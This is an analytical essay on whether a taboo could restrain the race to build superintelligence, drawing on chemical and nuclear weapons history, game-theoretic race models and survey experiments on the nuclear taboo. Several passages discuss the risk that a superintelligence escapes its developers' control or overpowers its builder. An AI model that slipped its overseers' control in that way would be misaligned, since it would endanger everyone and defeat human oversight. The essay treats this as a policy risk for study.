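Price and Tannenwald say that military establishments judged gas favourably on many occasions. They argue that it would have been enormously effective against Japanese troops in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands, and that the United States did not use it there even though it had no need to fear retaliation in kind. The claim about retaliation is open to doubt, since Japan had gas and used it in China.

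Scharre and Lamberth argue instead that governments held back from using gas in the Second World War because they knew by then that it would not decide a campaign and that the enemy would answer in kind. Price and Tannenwald accept that fear of retaliation played a part, but ask why it restrained gas when it did not prevent the bombing of cities or attacks on merchant ships. Scharre and Lamberth's answer is that "no gas" was a simple line, and that leaders could keep gas in central stockpiles so that no junior officer could cross that line by mistake. Neither account explains the restraint by gas's low usefulness alone.

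Price's history is strong evidence against the claim that states ban only useless weapons, but weaker evidence that they would ban a weapon that wins wars. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, under 1% of the dead, and had little effect on its outcome. Restraint was also weakest towards enemies who could not retaliate with gas. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36 and defended this by saying Ethiopia was not a civilised nation.

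The stigma against chemical weapons also took time to develop. In *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, an interview for the history programme BackStory, Price said that the longer states went without using the weapons, the more people believed that nobody should ever use them. He argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo 2* that by 2013 even the gas attacks in Syria were reinforcing the taboo, because both sides denied responsibility.

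### Nuclear weapons: stigmatized in use, prized in possession

Nuclear weapons are the hard case for the hypothesis because nobody doubts their power. They are also more horrible than gas by any measure Scharre and Lamberth use, yet the states that own them have refused to disarm. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to the weapons' military value.

The atomic bomb's effects did not automatically stigmatize it. American commanders treated the atomic attacks on Japan as a continuation of their firebombing, and most Americans approved. Price and Tannenwald date the stigma against nuclear use to the later arrival of thermonuclear weapons, which seemed out of proportion to any aim in war. The stigma then spread to small nuclear weapons and helped defeat plans for "peaceful nuclear explosions" in civil engineering.

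So nuclear weapons were stigmatized despite their power, but the stigma covered only their use, which let the nuclear powers keep most of the benefit. To states without them, this looks like a double standard. Several Arab governments opposed the Chemical Weapons Convention, arguing that Israel and the Western powers were keeping their own weapons of mass destruction.

It is hard to see an equivalent bargain for superintelligence. Its value comes from running it, so an owner who left it switched off would gain little. A state could keep chips, data and engineers ready to build a superintelligence quickly if a rival broke the ban. This would give the state some protection, but every other state would then have to worry about how quickly it could start building.

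### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage in 2014 as a technological or other lead large enough for "complete world domination". This is a much higher standard than winning a war, and even the atomic bomb did not meet it. The United States had a virtual monopoly on usable nuclear force for about ten years, but it still could not settle crises in Berlin and Korea on its own terms.

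*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains why people expect more from AI. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Such systems could automate most labour, including scientific research. Many of them working together could speed up economic growth and invention, and their owner could turn that lead into military superiority. This might happen very fast if AI systems improved their successors, which would then do the same, a feedback loop researchers call an intelligence explosion.

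In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) identify two conditions for what they call a decisive military advantage, meaning dominance over every state without superintelligence. Military capability would have to jump very quickly, because a gradual rise would give other states time to build their own systems or interfere. The new system would also have to defeat existing deterrents, above all an enemy's ability to strike back with nuclear weapons. To test the case for racing, Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would meet both conditions, but they do not claim that it would.

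Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would be enough to give a state a decisive advantage. If AI progress consists of many small steps, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader would then need a long lead, which may be hard to get. Military power also depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which factories still have to build. As returns to extra computing power and data fall, pushing the frontier forward becomes harder than catching up. A rival can also train its own model on the leader's outputs, or steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not expect AI companies to be able to stop a determined state from doing so any time soon.

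If theft failed, a rival might turn to sabotage or missile strikes on data centres. Katzke and Futerman describe this as a dilemma for the leading state, because rivals may keep pace if their spies can get into its project and may attack if they can't.

The usual answer to these doubts is that an intelligence explosion might open a wide lead before anyone could react. But an owner has an advantage only while it controls the system, and both papers argue that very rapid progress would make control harder to keep. Developers would have less time to find methods of control, and methods that worked on weaker systems might fail on stronger ones. Katzke and Futerman share Miotti and Hunt's worry that the system could overpower its builder.

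Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that none of this is conclusive. Better algorithms might let the leader pull away, and better security might protect its models. Gas and airships also suggest that such doubts will not protect a ban unless governments share them. Gradual progress would make the prize smaller, but it would also pose a problem for a taboo because no single step would look like crossing the line.

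### A product that may not obey its owner

None of the bans in the table had to stop a civilian industry from developing its best product. American shops sell expanding bullets for hunting and self-defence, and governments could forbid gas in war without closing chemical plants. A superintelligent system that planned a military campaign might also be the product a company hoped to sell to hospitals and banks. A country that gave it up would lose income and perhaps medical progress as well as military power, and companies would have their own reasons to resist a ban.

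Scharre and Lamberth compare AI to electricity and think "no AI" would be as unworkable as a promise by nineteenth-century states to do without industry. Katzke and Futerman agree about AI in general, but argue that a superintelligence project would be different because it would need the very largest data centres, and because no economy can depend on a system that does not exist yet. The second point gives a ban on superintelligence an advantage over the bans on gas and mines, because armies already had those weapons in stock by the time of the later treaties. The first point is weaker because companies build very large data centres for commercial AI too, and Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

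The danger of losing control of a superintelligence could make restraint easier. Nothing in the table posed quite this risk, but gas came closest. At the Battle of Loos in 1915, the wind blew British chlorine back over the British lines. The army kept using gas, and before long both sides were firing it in artillery shells, which carried it clear of their own trenches. If governments see loss of control as a similar engineering problem, they will try to solve it and keep developing superintelligence.

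Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. The government considers a Chinese superintelligence equally disastrous whether or not China keeps control of it. With those odds, a state that cares only about its survival will build. The result changes if the government thinks its own system is more likely to escape, or that China is less likely to build one. Katzke and Futerman believe that both states would prefer to hold back if each could trust the other to do the same, a situation known as a trust dilemma.

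## Game models of restraint: relative gains and the advantage of the less careful

Many opponents of a ban on superintelligence see the race as a prisoner's dilemma rather than a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. A norm could prevent a race in a trust dilemma by making each government confident that the other would hold back, but in a prisoner's dilemma a government with that confidence would take advantage of its rival's restraint and race.

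Game theorists tell the two apart by writing down a payoff for every combination of choices. They then look for stable combinations, called Nash equilibria, in which neither player could do better by changing only its own choice.

### Relative gains

The realist worry about relative gains has an algebraic form, which the political scientist Joseph Grieco gave in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988):

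U = V − k(W − V)

U is the value a state places on a deal, V is its own payoff, W is its partner's payoff, and k measures how much the state minds a gap between the two payoffs. Grieco expected k to be higher between old enemies than between allies, and higher in security matters than in economic ones.

Suppose a trade agreement would earn one country $3 billion and its rival $5 billion. If the first country's k is 1, it values the deal at 3 − 2 = 1 and signs. If its k is 2, it values the deal at 3 − 4 = −1 and refuses, even though signing would make it $3 billion richer. The rival could save the deal by handing over $1 billion, which would close the gap. A superintelligence would be harder to share this way. The winner could promise the loser part of the benefits, but nobody could enforce the promise if the winner had a decisive advantage.

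Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) finds similar behaviour among states that care only about their own payoffs, not about gaps for their own sake. In its model, a state that gains more today may use the difference to attack tomorrow. If war would do an attacker little enough harm to be tempting, a gap is dangerous and cooperation breaks down. If war would be very harmful, the same states accept unequal deals. Nuclear deterrence makes the expected harm from war between the United States and China very large, which may be one reason they have traded so much. A superintelligence that could defeat nuclear deterrence would remove that protection.

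The political scientist Duncan Snidal found that relative gains obstruct cooperation most between two states and much less among several, and that they matter much less if the game is not already a prisoner's dilemma. In a published exchange (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, and that Powell had left out other reasons states might care about gaps in gains. Snidal answered with a further proof of his main result. His first finding offers little comfort about superintelligence, since most people who discuss the race think only two states could win it.

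States do sometimes sign agreements that give the other side more. In 1993 India and China reaffirmed the status quo that China had largely imposed on their disputed border after the fighting of 1962. The essay *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) counts this as a relative loss for India, which got less than it wanted while China kept what it held.

### The case against stopping first

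Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known argument for racing in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Katzke and Futerman quote his prediction that states with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher who disagrees with him, quotes a passage in which he calls an international safety treaty "fanciful".

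James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, made a similar case against the Statement on Superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes his warning that a unilateral moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". His example was Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. The paper places that announcement shortly after the Statement, but CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) links to NBC News coverage of it from 4 October, more than two weeks before the Statement. Alibaba was therefore not exploiting a Western campaign for restraint, although its plans do show that a Chinese company also wants to build superintelligence.

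Critics of the American bill made the same argument. ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, argues that the bill would "hand Beijing a strategic advantage", since China would not stop just because the United States did. AEI's *Stop the AI Pause* cites the Soviet Union, which ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced to develop them.

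Campaigners reply that they do not want one country to stop alone, and ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* calls for a prohibition that would bind China too. There is also some doubt about how hard China is racing. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that China is taking a different approach rather than racing to AGI. It also notes that Alibaba's $53 billion covers three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025.

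This reply doesn't answer Aschenbrenner's objection, because he expects a joint agreement to fail too. Whether he is right depends partly on whether each side would gain by cheating on an agreement the other side kept.

### From racing teams to pausing states

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, an early formal model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of skill and decides how careful to be, and being careful slows it down. The fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends only on how careful that team was. Teams cut more corners when they strongly dislike the idea of a rival winning. Having more teams can also increase the danger. Surprisingly, teams cut more corners when they know more about each other's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see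 exactly what it would gain by cutting corners.

In that model, disaster is never worse for a team than losing to its worst enemy. Roussel and colleagues drop this assumption. They also replace the sliding scale of care with a choice between two policies, racing and pausing, and describe the contest between two states with four variables:

- Δ is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. When it is zero, the two states are level.
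- W is the winner's advantage (it has nothing to do with Grieco's W). At 1 the loser gets nothing, and at 0 it benefits as much as the winner.
- C is the cost of losing control of a superintelligence, measured in units of a safe win. Both states pay it, and it can be greater than 1.
- σ is uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is low, even a small lead makes victory very likely.

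If the winner keeps control, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W. If the winner loses control, the result is a catastrophe and both get −C. The winner keeps control with probability s, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is 50% when they are level. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ for the racing state.

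Take two level states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. B is then 1.5, so a lone racer improves its odds by a factor of about 4.5, and its chance of winning rises from 50% to 82%. If C is 2, racing alone is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 2), or about 0.45. Working out the other three combinations in the same way gives one state's payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.06 |
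| Race | 0.45 | 0.13 |

Each state does slightly better by pausing if its rival pauses, and better by racing if its rival races. Joint pausing and joint racing are therefore both stable, but the two states prefer joint pausing.

### Four thresholds and four worlds

Roussel and colleagues then ask how large C must be before a state will pause. They derive one threshold for a state whose rival pauses and a higher one for a state whose rival races. If P is the state's own chance of winning when both make the same choice, the two conditions are:

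Pause if the rival pauses: C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

Pause even if the rival races: C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

Applying both conditions to the leader and the laggard gives four thresholds. With W = 1, s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, they are:

| Minimum cost of losing control | Level states | Leader, Δ = 0.2 | Laggard, Δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To pause if the rival pauses | 1.6 | −0.4 | 3.6 |
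| To pause even if the rival races | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues use the thresholds to divide the possible situations into four worlds. When the two states are level, a cost below 1.6 puts them in Preemption, where both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in Trust, where both racing and both pausing are stable outcomes. Above 8.9 they are in Safe Harmony, where each would pause whatever the other did.

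The fourth world, Subversion, appears when one state is ahead. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and the cost is again 2. The leader's thresholds are both below 2, so it pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard's are both above 2, so it races. The leader already has an 88% chance of winning an equal contest and gains little from taking more risk. The laggard has a 12% chance, which it can raise to 38% by racing while the leader pauses. This resembles the outcome Pethokoukis fears, but here the leader knows the laggard will race and still prefers to pause.

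A norm could matter most in the Trust world, where each state's decision depends on what it expects the other to do. Under the payoffs above, a level state facing a cost of 2 should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 79% likely to pause. At a cost of 5, about 20% is enough, while at 1.6 the state must be almost certain. If the cost is 2 and American officials think there is a 60% chance that China will hold back, they should race. If a widely shared norm, together with some way of checking compliance, raised that estimate to 85%, they should pause, even if nobody in either government thought that building superintelligence was wrong. This is close to Schelling's view of how a conspicuous line restrains enemies.

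This effect occurs only when the rivals are closely matched. On the same assumptions, the Trust world disappears once the leader would win an equal contest about four times in five. The norm would then have to work by penalizing racing. In the Subversion example, the laggard gets 0.21 by racing and 0.12 by pausing, so it would hold back if sanctions or disgrace lowered its payoff from racing by more than 0.09. If a safe win means dominating the world, a penalty worth 9% of that win is still very heavy.

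Less extreme assumptions make pausing easier. If uncertainty doubles to σ = 0.2, the thresholds for level states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. If W falls to 0.7, so that the loser keeps some of the benefits, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. The doubts about whether the prize would be decisive therefore favour a norm here, provided governments share them.

### Pausing while still trying to win

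Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their manuscript has not been peer reviewed. Its central number, a 15% risk, is an assumption. They describe it as grounded in surveys of AI researchers, but the surveys they cite do not measure it. In one, between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of very bad outcomes. An earlier survey put the chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%, while median forecasts for human extinction are often around 5%. A wide range of figures would fit these results as well as 15% does.

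Raising s makes racing more dangerous but also makes a racing state faster, so states become more willing to pause together and less willing to pause alone. If the risk is 5%, level states will pause together once the cost reaches 2.9, but neither will pause against a racing rival until it reaches 5.2. If the risk is 30%, the thresholds are 0.6 and about 21. In reality, though, some reckless shortcuts might save hardly any time.

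A more serious problem with applying the model to a taboo is that a state that "pauses" can still win. When two evenly matched states both pause, each has an even chance of ending up with a safe superintelligence, so the joint pause is worth 0.50 to each. In effect, they have agreed to develop superintelligence with great care. Under the prohibition that campaigners want, neither state would win, and the value of a joint pause would depend on how much each state liked a world without superintelligence.

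The leader's behaviour depends heavily on whether it can still win after pausing. In the Subversion example, it has a 62% chance of winning even if it pauses and the laggard races. If pausing meant giving up any chance of winning, and the laggard then finished, the leader's expected payoff would be −0.30 from pausing and 0.45 from racing. It would race, and the Subversion example would become another case of Preemption.

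*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* defines a pause in a way that is closer to a prohibition. If both sides pause, nobody builds anything, and a state that builds alone always finishes. A joint pause is stable if the risk of doom times its badness exceeds the chance of success times the value of winning. At a 10% risk, this means doom must be at least nine times as bad as winning is good. At a 15% risk, it must be about 5.7 times as bad.

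That figure is not directly comparable with the 1.6 of Roussel and colleagues, because the essay measures gains and losses relative to the present situation, while they set the payoff for a safe loss at zero when W = 1. The essay assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good, which makes its threshold about 2.3 on their scale. So a stricter definition of pausing raises the threshold for cooperation, but cooperation remains possible.

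The essay also points out that fear of losing to China cannot turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma, however terrible a Chinese victory would be, because there is nobody to lose to if China is pausing. A state that would cheat on a reliable agreement must want to win, or doubt that the danger is serious. Aschenbrenner's worry about Chinese dominance is a reason to insist on verification, but it does not show that verification would be useless.

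Concern for relative gains could change this. If Grieco's k is added to the level example with a cost of 2, racing against a pausing rival becomes the better choice once k exceeds about 0.1. The trust dilemma then becomes a prisoner's dilemma. At a cost of 5, k has to exceed about 0.8. That fits Snidal's finding that relative gains matter less when the original game is far from a prisoner's dilemma. But the calculation may count the same concern twice, because a winner's advantage of 1 already gives the loser nothing.

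Two of the seven people who wrote the paper, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, work for the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence. Other members of the institute commented on drafts. Anyone can check the algebra, but these ties are a reason to look closely at the choices that make a moratorium appear rational. The paper's claim that governments increasingly fear losing control is weaker than its mathematics, because much of the evidence for it dates from 2023 and 2024. That evidence includes President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Roussel and colleagues themselves think the room for a moratorium currently appears limited.

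### Two more games

Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma because they think it risks a great-power war, loss of control, and the end of democracy inside the winning country. A government that controlled a superintelligence could dominate its own citizens as easily as foreign armies. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. (The argument requires reading each pair in their table with the column player's payoff first.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above about 11%. They conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

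The 79% in the earlier example and the 11% here come from games of the same type, so classifying the race as a trust dilemma does little to show how much trust it needs. Katzke and Futerman also doubt that public pledges could change the payoffs, because no realistic social penalty matters much to a state that thinks its survival is at stake. On their account, a taboo could help states predict each other, but the disgrace of breaking it would not deter such a state.

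Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the RAND Corporation, are less committed to one game. Two identical countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. A country that keeps to the baseline pace while its rival accelerates finishes first with probability x, which is less than a half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

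(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game, with the same two stable outcomes as a trust dilemma, if c is larger. Suppose winning is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and the slower country has a 20% chance of finishing first. The left side is then 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. A shared cost of 1 would make it a prisoner's dilemma, and a cost of 3 would make it a coordination game.

In this model, no cost c is high enough to make a country hold back alone. Once its rival accelerates, the country bears c whether or not it accelerates too, so it accelerates to improve its chance of winning. Safe Harmony is impossible, and the outcome depends on whether each side believes the other will comply.

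Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until someone builds AGI, collecting returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Let p be the chance that a round passes without AGI. If each country sticks to one policy throughout, joint restraint is stable when its interim return exceeds the return from accelerating alone by more than ((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c). With the same numbers and c = 1, the required margin is about 0.07 when the chance of AGI is 5% per round, and 1.4 when it is 50%. A norm that holds while AGI seems distant could therefore fail as it approaches, as the weakness claim predicts. If the cost c were above 2.4, restraint would be stable even without a higher interim return.

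Countries that remember each other's behaviour can do better by agreeing to hold back as long as neither cheats, and to accelerate permanently after the first breach. But the threat of acceleration weakens near the end of the race, because the country that finishes first may never face the punishment. The agreement also requires each side to notice cheating in time.

Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that mutual sabotage is the stable outcome. Adding "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes catastrophic risks that build up over time. In these models, whether a norm could hold depends largely on how large governments believe the shared danger to be. The models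 can't establish how large that danger is, or whether American and Chinese leaders see it the same way.

### How restraint can favour the careless

Actors other than governments might also build a superintelligence, and adding more developers creates a problem that two-player games leave out. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called it the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Suppose several people can each take a risky step on behalf of everyone, and each judges independently whether it is wise. Even if they all mean well, their judgments will differ, and the step will happen if just one of them judges it wise.

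If each of n developers has a probability p of going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 10%, the chance is 41% for five developers, 65% for ten and 88% for twenty. To keep the total chance at 10% with ten developers, a norm would have to reduce each one's probability to about 1%. (If they read the same research and listen to the same critics, their decisions are not really independent, and the total will be lower than the formula suggests.)

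The formula treats all developers alike, but the ones most responsive to moral criticism may also be the most careful. Sceptics therefore expect adverse selection, and AEI's argument that good actors need AI to block bad ones rests on the same concern.

An invented example shows when the effect would matter. Four developers are working on superintelligence, and one of them is certain to finish. Three are careful, and each has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it finishes first. The fourth is reckless and has a 30% chance. If all four are equally likely to win, the overall risk of catastrophe is (5 + 5 + 5 + 30)/4, or 11.25%.

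Suppose a taboo leads the three careful developers to quit. If the reckless one is still certain to finish, the risk rises from 11.25% to 30%. The taboo reduces the total risk only if it cuts the chance that anyone finishes to below 37.5% (11.25/30). If only one careful developer quits, the average risk among the remaining three is 13.3%, and the chance that anyone finishes has to fall below 84%.

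Those figures assume that the reckless developer stays equally reckless and capable. Without competitors it might slow down and take more care, as the model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests. If its own risk fell to 15%, the taboo would reduce the total risk as long as the chance of finishing fell below 75%. It might also struggle to finish without leaders to copy. But it might hire the engineers the careful developers let go. The backfire claim is strongest where the remaining developer has its own money, chips and skilled staff, and does not need to copy anyone.

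Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acted on similar reasoning in February 2026. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a pledge to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

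The change also suited Anthropic commercially, so we cannot tell from the decision alone how much the safety argument mattered. That argument holds only if the company really is safer than its rivals and its own progress does not make them go faster. When both are true, the invented example supports its decision. If one firm quit, the chance that someone finishes would probably not fall from 100% to 84%, so a careful firm that quits alone makes things worse. Each of the three careful developers can reason this way, however, and then none quits. They might all accept a rule that also stopped the reckless developer, but none has a reason to quit first.

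## Survey experiments on nuclear and chemical weapons

Game modellers have to specify what the players want, while survey researchers try to measure it. They ask people to imagine a war and to judge whether their government should use a weapon that most of the world condemns. *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) reports that scholars have published about ninety articles on the nuclear taboo in the past decade, and that more than 40% of them rely mainly on surveys.

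### How an experiment can detect a taboo

The researcher writes several versions of a short scenario that differ in one detail, and a computer assigns each respondent to a version at random. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, politics and temperament. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the researcher can attribute the difference to the changed detail.

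Researchers test for a taboo by varying how much the condemned weapon would achieve. One group might read that a nuclear missile and a conventional one are equally likely to destroy a target, while another reads that the nuclear missile is twice as likely to. People with no aversion to nuclear weapons will be indifferent in the first version. People who hold a norm against using them will choose the conventional missile in that version, but some will switch in the second because they weigh their disapproval against the gain. Under a taboo, hardly anyone should switch, because people who hold one don't consider breaking it an option. If approval rises with military advantage, that therefore counts against a taboo.

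However, average approval of a nuclear strike can rise with its military advantage even if many people hold a taboo against it. If half the population would never approve and the other half cares only about results, approval will rise until it reaches 50%. The rise rules out only a taboo that everyone shares. The share of people who hold the taboo can't exceed the share who refuse even when the weapon offers the greatest advantage, and it may be much smaller, because some of those people refuse for practical reasons.

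### Nuclear strikes

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) ran the experiment that most later studies copy. They asked Americans about a strike on an al-Qaeda laboratory and varied how well nuclear and conventional weapons would work against it. Respondents were much more willing to use nuclear weapons when those weapons would be more effective. Press and colleagues concluded that the public had only a weak aversion to nuclear use, with few of the characteristics of a taboo. Most people who opposed nuclear use seemed to fear setting a precedent that would lead other states to use nuclear weapons against America or its allies. This concern is closer to Schelling's reason for defending a conspicuous line than to moral revulsion.

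The best-known result comes from *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017), which recreates the choice the American government believed it faced in 1945 but sets it in a war with Iran. The United States can either launch a ground assault on Tehran, which would kill 20,000 American soldiers, or attack an Iranian city with a nuclear weapon. According to an abstract from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, 60% of respondents approved of the nuclear attack, whether it would kill 100,000 civilians or two million.

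These figures suggest that the nuclear taboo and the rule against killing civilians are both weak. They also fit poorly with the idea that people weigh consequences, because twenty times as many deaths should have changed some minds. Sagan and Valentino found that the prospect of more civilian deaths seemed to prompt beliefs about retribution and complicity, which respondents used to justify the attack. Stanford University (2017) reported that support was higher among Republicans, older people and those who approve of the death penalty for murder.

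*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) offers a psychological explanation, based on experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans. Psychic numbing (people's feelings fail to grow with the number of victims), the affect heuristic (people judge risks by the feelings they arouse) and the way an option's appeal changes with the alternative beside it all increased support for nuclear strikes, especially among people with strongly punitive attitudes. Even people who opposed nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as the projected deaths of American troops rose. A taboo that gives way when compatriots are in danger would be of little help in the crises for which campaigners want one.

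Some scholars suspected that Americans were unusual. *Kettles of Hawks*, by Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022), compared them with British, French and Israeli citizens. Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons and to target civilians, the French and Americans were about equal, and the British were consistently the least willing. In every country, though, a majority or near majority would support using nuclear weapons when they were more effective than the conventional options. Support fell as civilian deaths rose, so the flat 60% in the Iran experiment may partly reflect that particular scenario.

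In three experiments in the United States and one in India, Schwartz varied which country launched the strike, which earlier studies had held constant. He found no statistically significant difference between nuclear attacks by an ally and by respondents' own government, either in approval or in how moral people thought the attack was. Before seeing the results, he had registered a prediction that people would judge the ally's attack more harshly. Overall support was high. Respondents were less supportive when the country launching the strike was neither an ally nor a partner, but they were also less supportive of conventional strikes by such countries.

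This result matters for explanations of restraint that depend on reputation. Truman, Dulles and Nixon all worried about what allies would think. If allied publics would tolerate an American nuclear strike, then part of what restrained them was a mistake about public opinion, and a future leader who read the surveys could lose that fear. However, Schwartz's respondents were judging an imagined attack, and most of them lived in the United States. Dulles was worried about the reaction of Western Europeans, who might be within range of retaliation.

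Schwartz also challenges the assumption that moral feeling always favours restraint. He draws on virtuous violence theory, the idea that people usually support violence because they think it is right, for example to protect their own group. Someone who approves of a nuclear strike to save 20,000 soldiers may feel a duty to those soldiers. Campaigners against superintelligence could face the same reaction if voters came to see winning the race with China as protecting their country.

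### Chemical weapons and hidden support

In a 2023 study of 2,350 people in Britain and the United States, Smetana and two colleagues found more aversion to chemical strikes than to nuclear ones. The reason may be that people associate chemical weapons with "rogue" states. If so, the stigma depends partly on what kind of government uses the weapon, and people might judge the same act differently if their own government did it.

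People may also hide their real opinions in surveys. Respondents who say they oppose chemical weapons might sincerely think them wrong, or might only know that people are expected to say so. Blair, Chu and Schwartz tried to distinguish these cases in 2022 with a list experiment, which lets respondents reveal an embarrassing opinion without openly admitting it.

In a list experiment, a researcher gives one group a list of, say, three harmless statements and asks how many each person agrees with, but not which ones. Another group gets the same three statements plus a sensitive one, such as "The military should use chemical weapons if they would save soldiers' lives." Nobody can tell from the answer "two" whether a person endorsed the sensitive statement. The groups are alike on average, so any difference between their averages must come from the extra statement. If the first group agrees with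 1.80 statements on average and the second with 2.05, about 25% of the second group endorsed the sensitive one.

Blair, Chu and Schwartz found that most respondents opposed using chemical weapons. About 10% supported it openly and another 15% only privately, so three in five supporters did not openly say so.

These figures are imprecise because the harmless statements in a list experiment add a lot of random variation to each person's count. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of one statement, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, compared with under three for a direct question with 500 respondents and 10% support. The method also fails to protect anyone who agrees with every statement on the longer list, because that count reveals that they agree with the sensitive one.

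A sceptic can cite the hidden 15% as evidence that the taboo is shallower than it looks. The same figure also shows that the stigma affects what people say, because people only hide an opinion when they expect disapproval. A norm can restrain people who privately reject it, as it did Eisenhower and Dulles, as long as they think others believe in it. It may also collapse quickly if they discover how many others privately reject it too.

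### Evidence for a stronger norm

Several experiments are more encouraging. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the Iran scenario but reminded respondents of the ethical and legal norms against targeting civilians, and support for bombing the city fell. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found that vivid descriptions of the aftermath of a nuclear explosion also reduced support. Both studies suggest that the high approval rates depend partly on what the questionnaire leaves out. In a real crisis, lawyers, protesters and pictures of burned children could lower support, but pictures of dead soldiers could raise it.

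In 2025 Sagan and Valentino reported that warnings about precedent held up better against counterarguments than moral claims did. This agrees with the 2013 finding about why people opposed nuclear use and suggests that campaigners should not rely on moral language alone.

Support is also low in some scenarios without any reminder. Smetana and colleagues note that studies of nuclear first use against Russia and North Korea found little public enthusiasm. Schwartz replies that these are easy tests for the norm because both countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons. He adds that even the studies in which reminders or descriptions lowered support found no absolute prohibition.

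*Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for a norm. It uses a conjoint experiment, in which respondents compare options that differ in several ways at once. In January 2023, 1,046 American adults read about a conflict in which Japan faced China and Russia. The American military was considering a strike on a factory that made weapons for enemy warships. Each possible strike combined a target country, one of six weapons, a 65% or 95% chance of success, and a death toll of "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people. Respondents saw ten pairs of strikes, rated every strike from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval), and chose one from each pair.

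Because the computer combined these features at random, Allison and colleagues could estimate how much each one moved the ratings while the others stayed the same:

| Change to the strike | Effect on approval, in points |
|---|---|
| Cyber weapon instead of a conventional one | +0.06 |
| Cluster munitions instead | −0.24 |
| Chemical weapon instead | −0.73 |
| Biological weapon instead | −0.76 |
| Nuclear weapon instead | −0.91 |
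| Success 95% likely rather than 65% | +0.18 |
| "A massive amount of" deaths rather than "some" | −0.57 |

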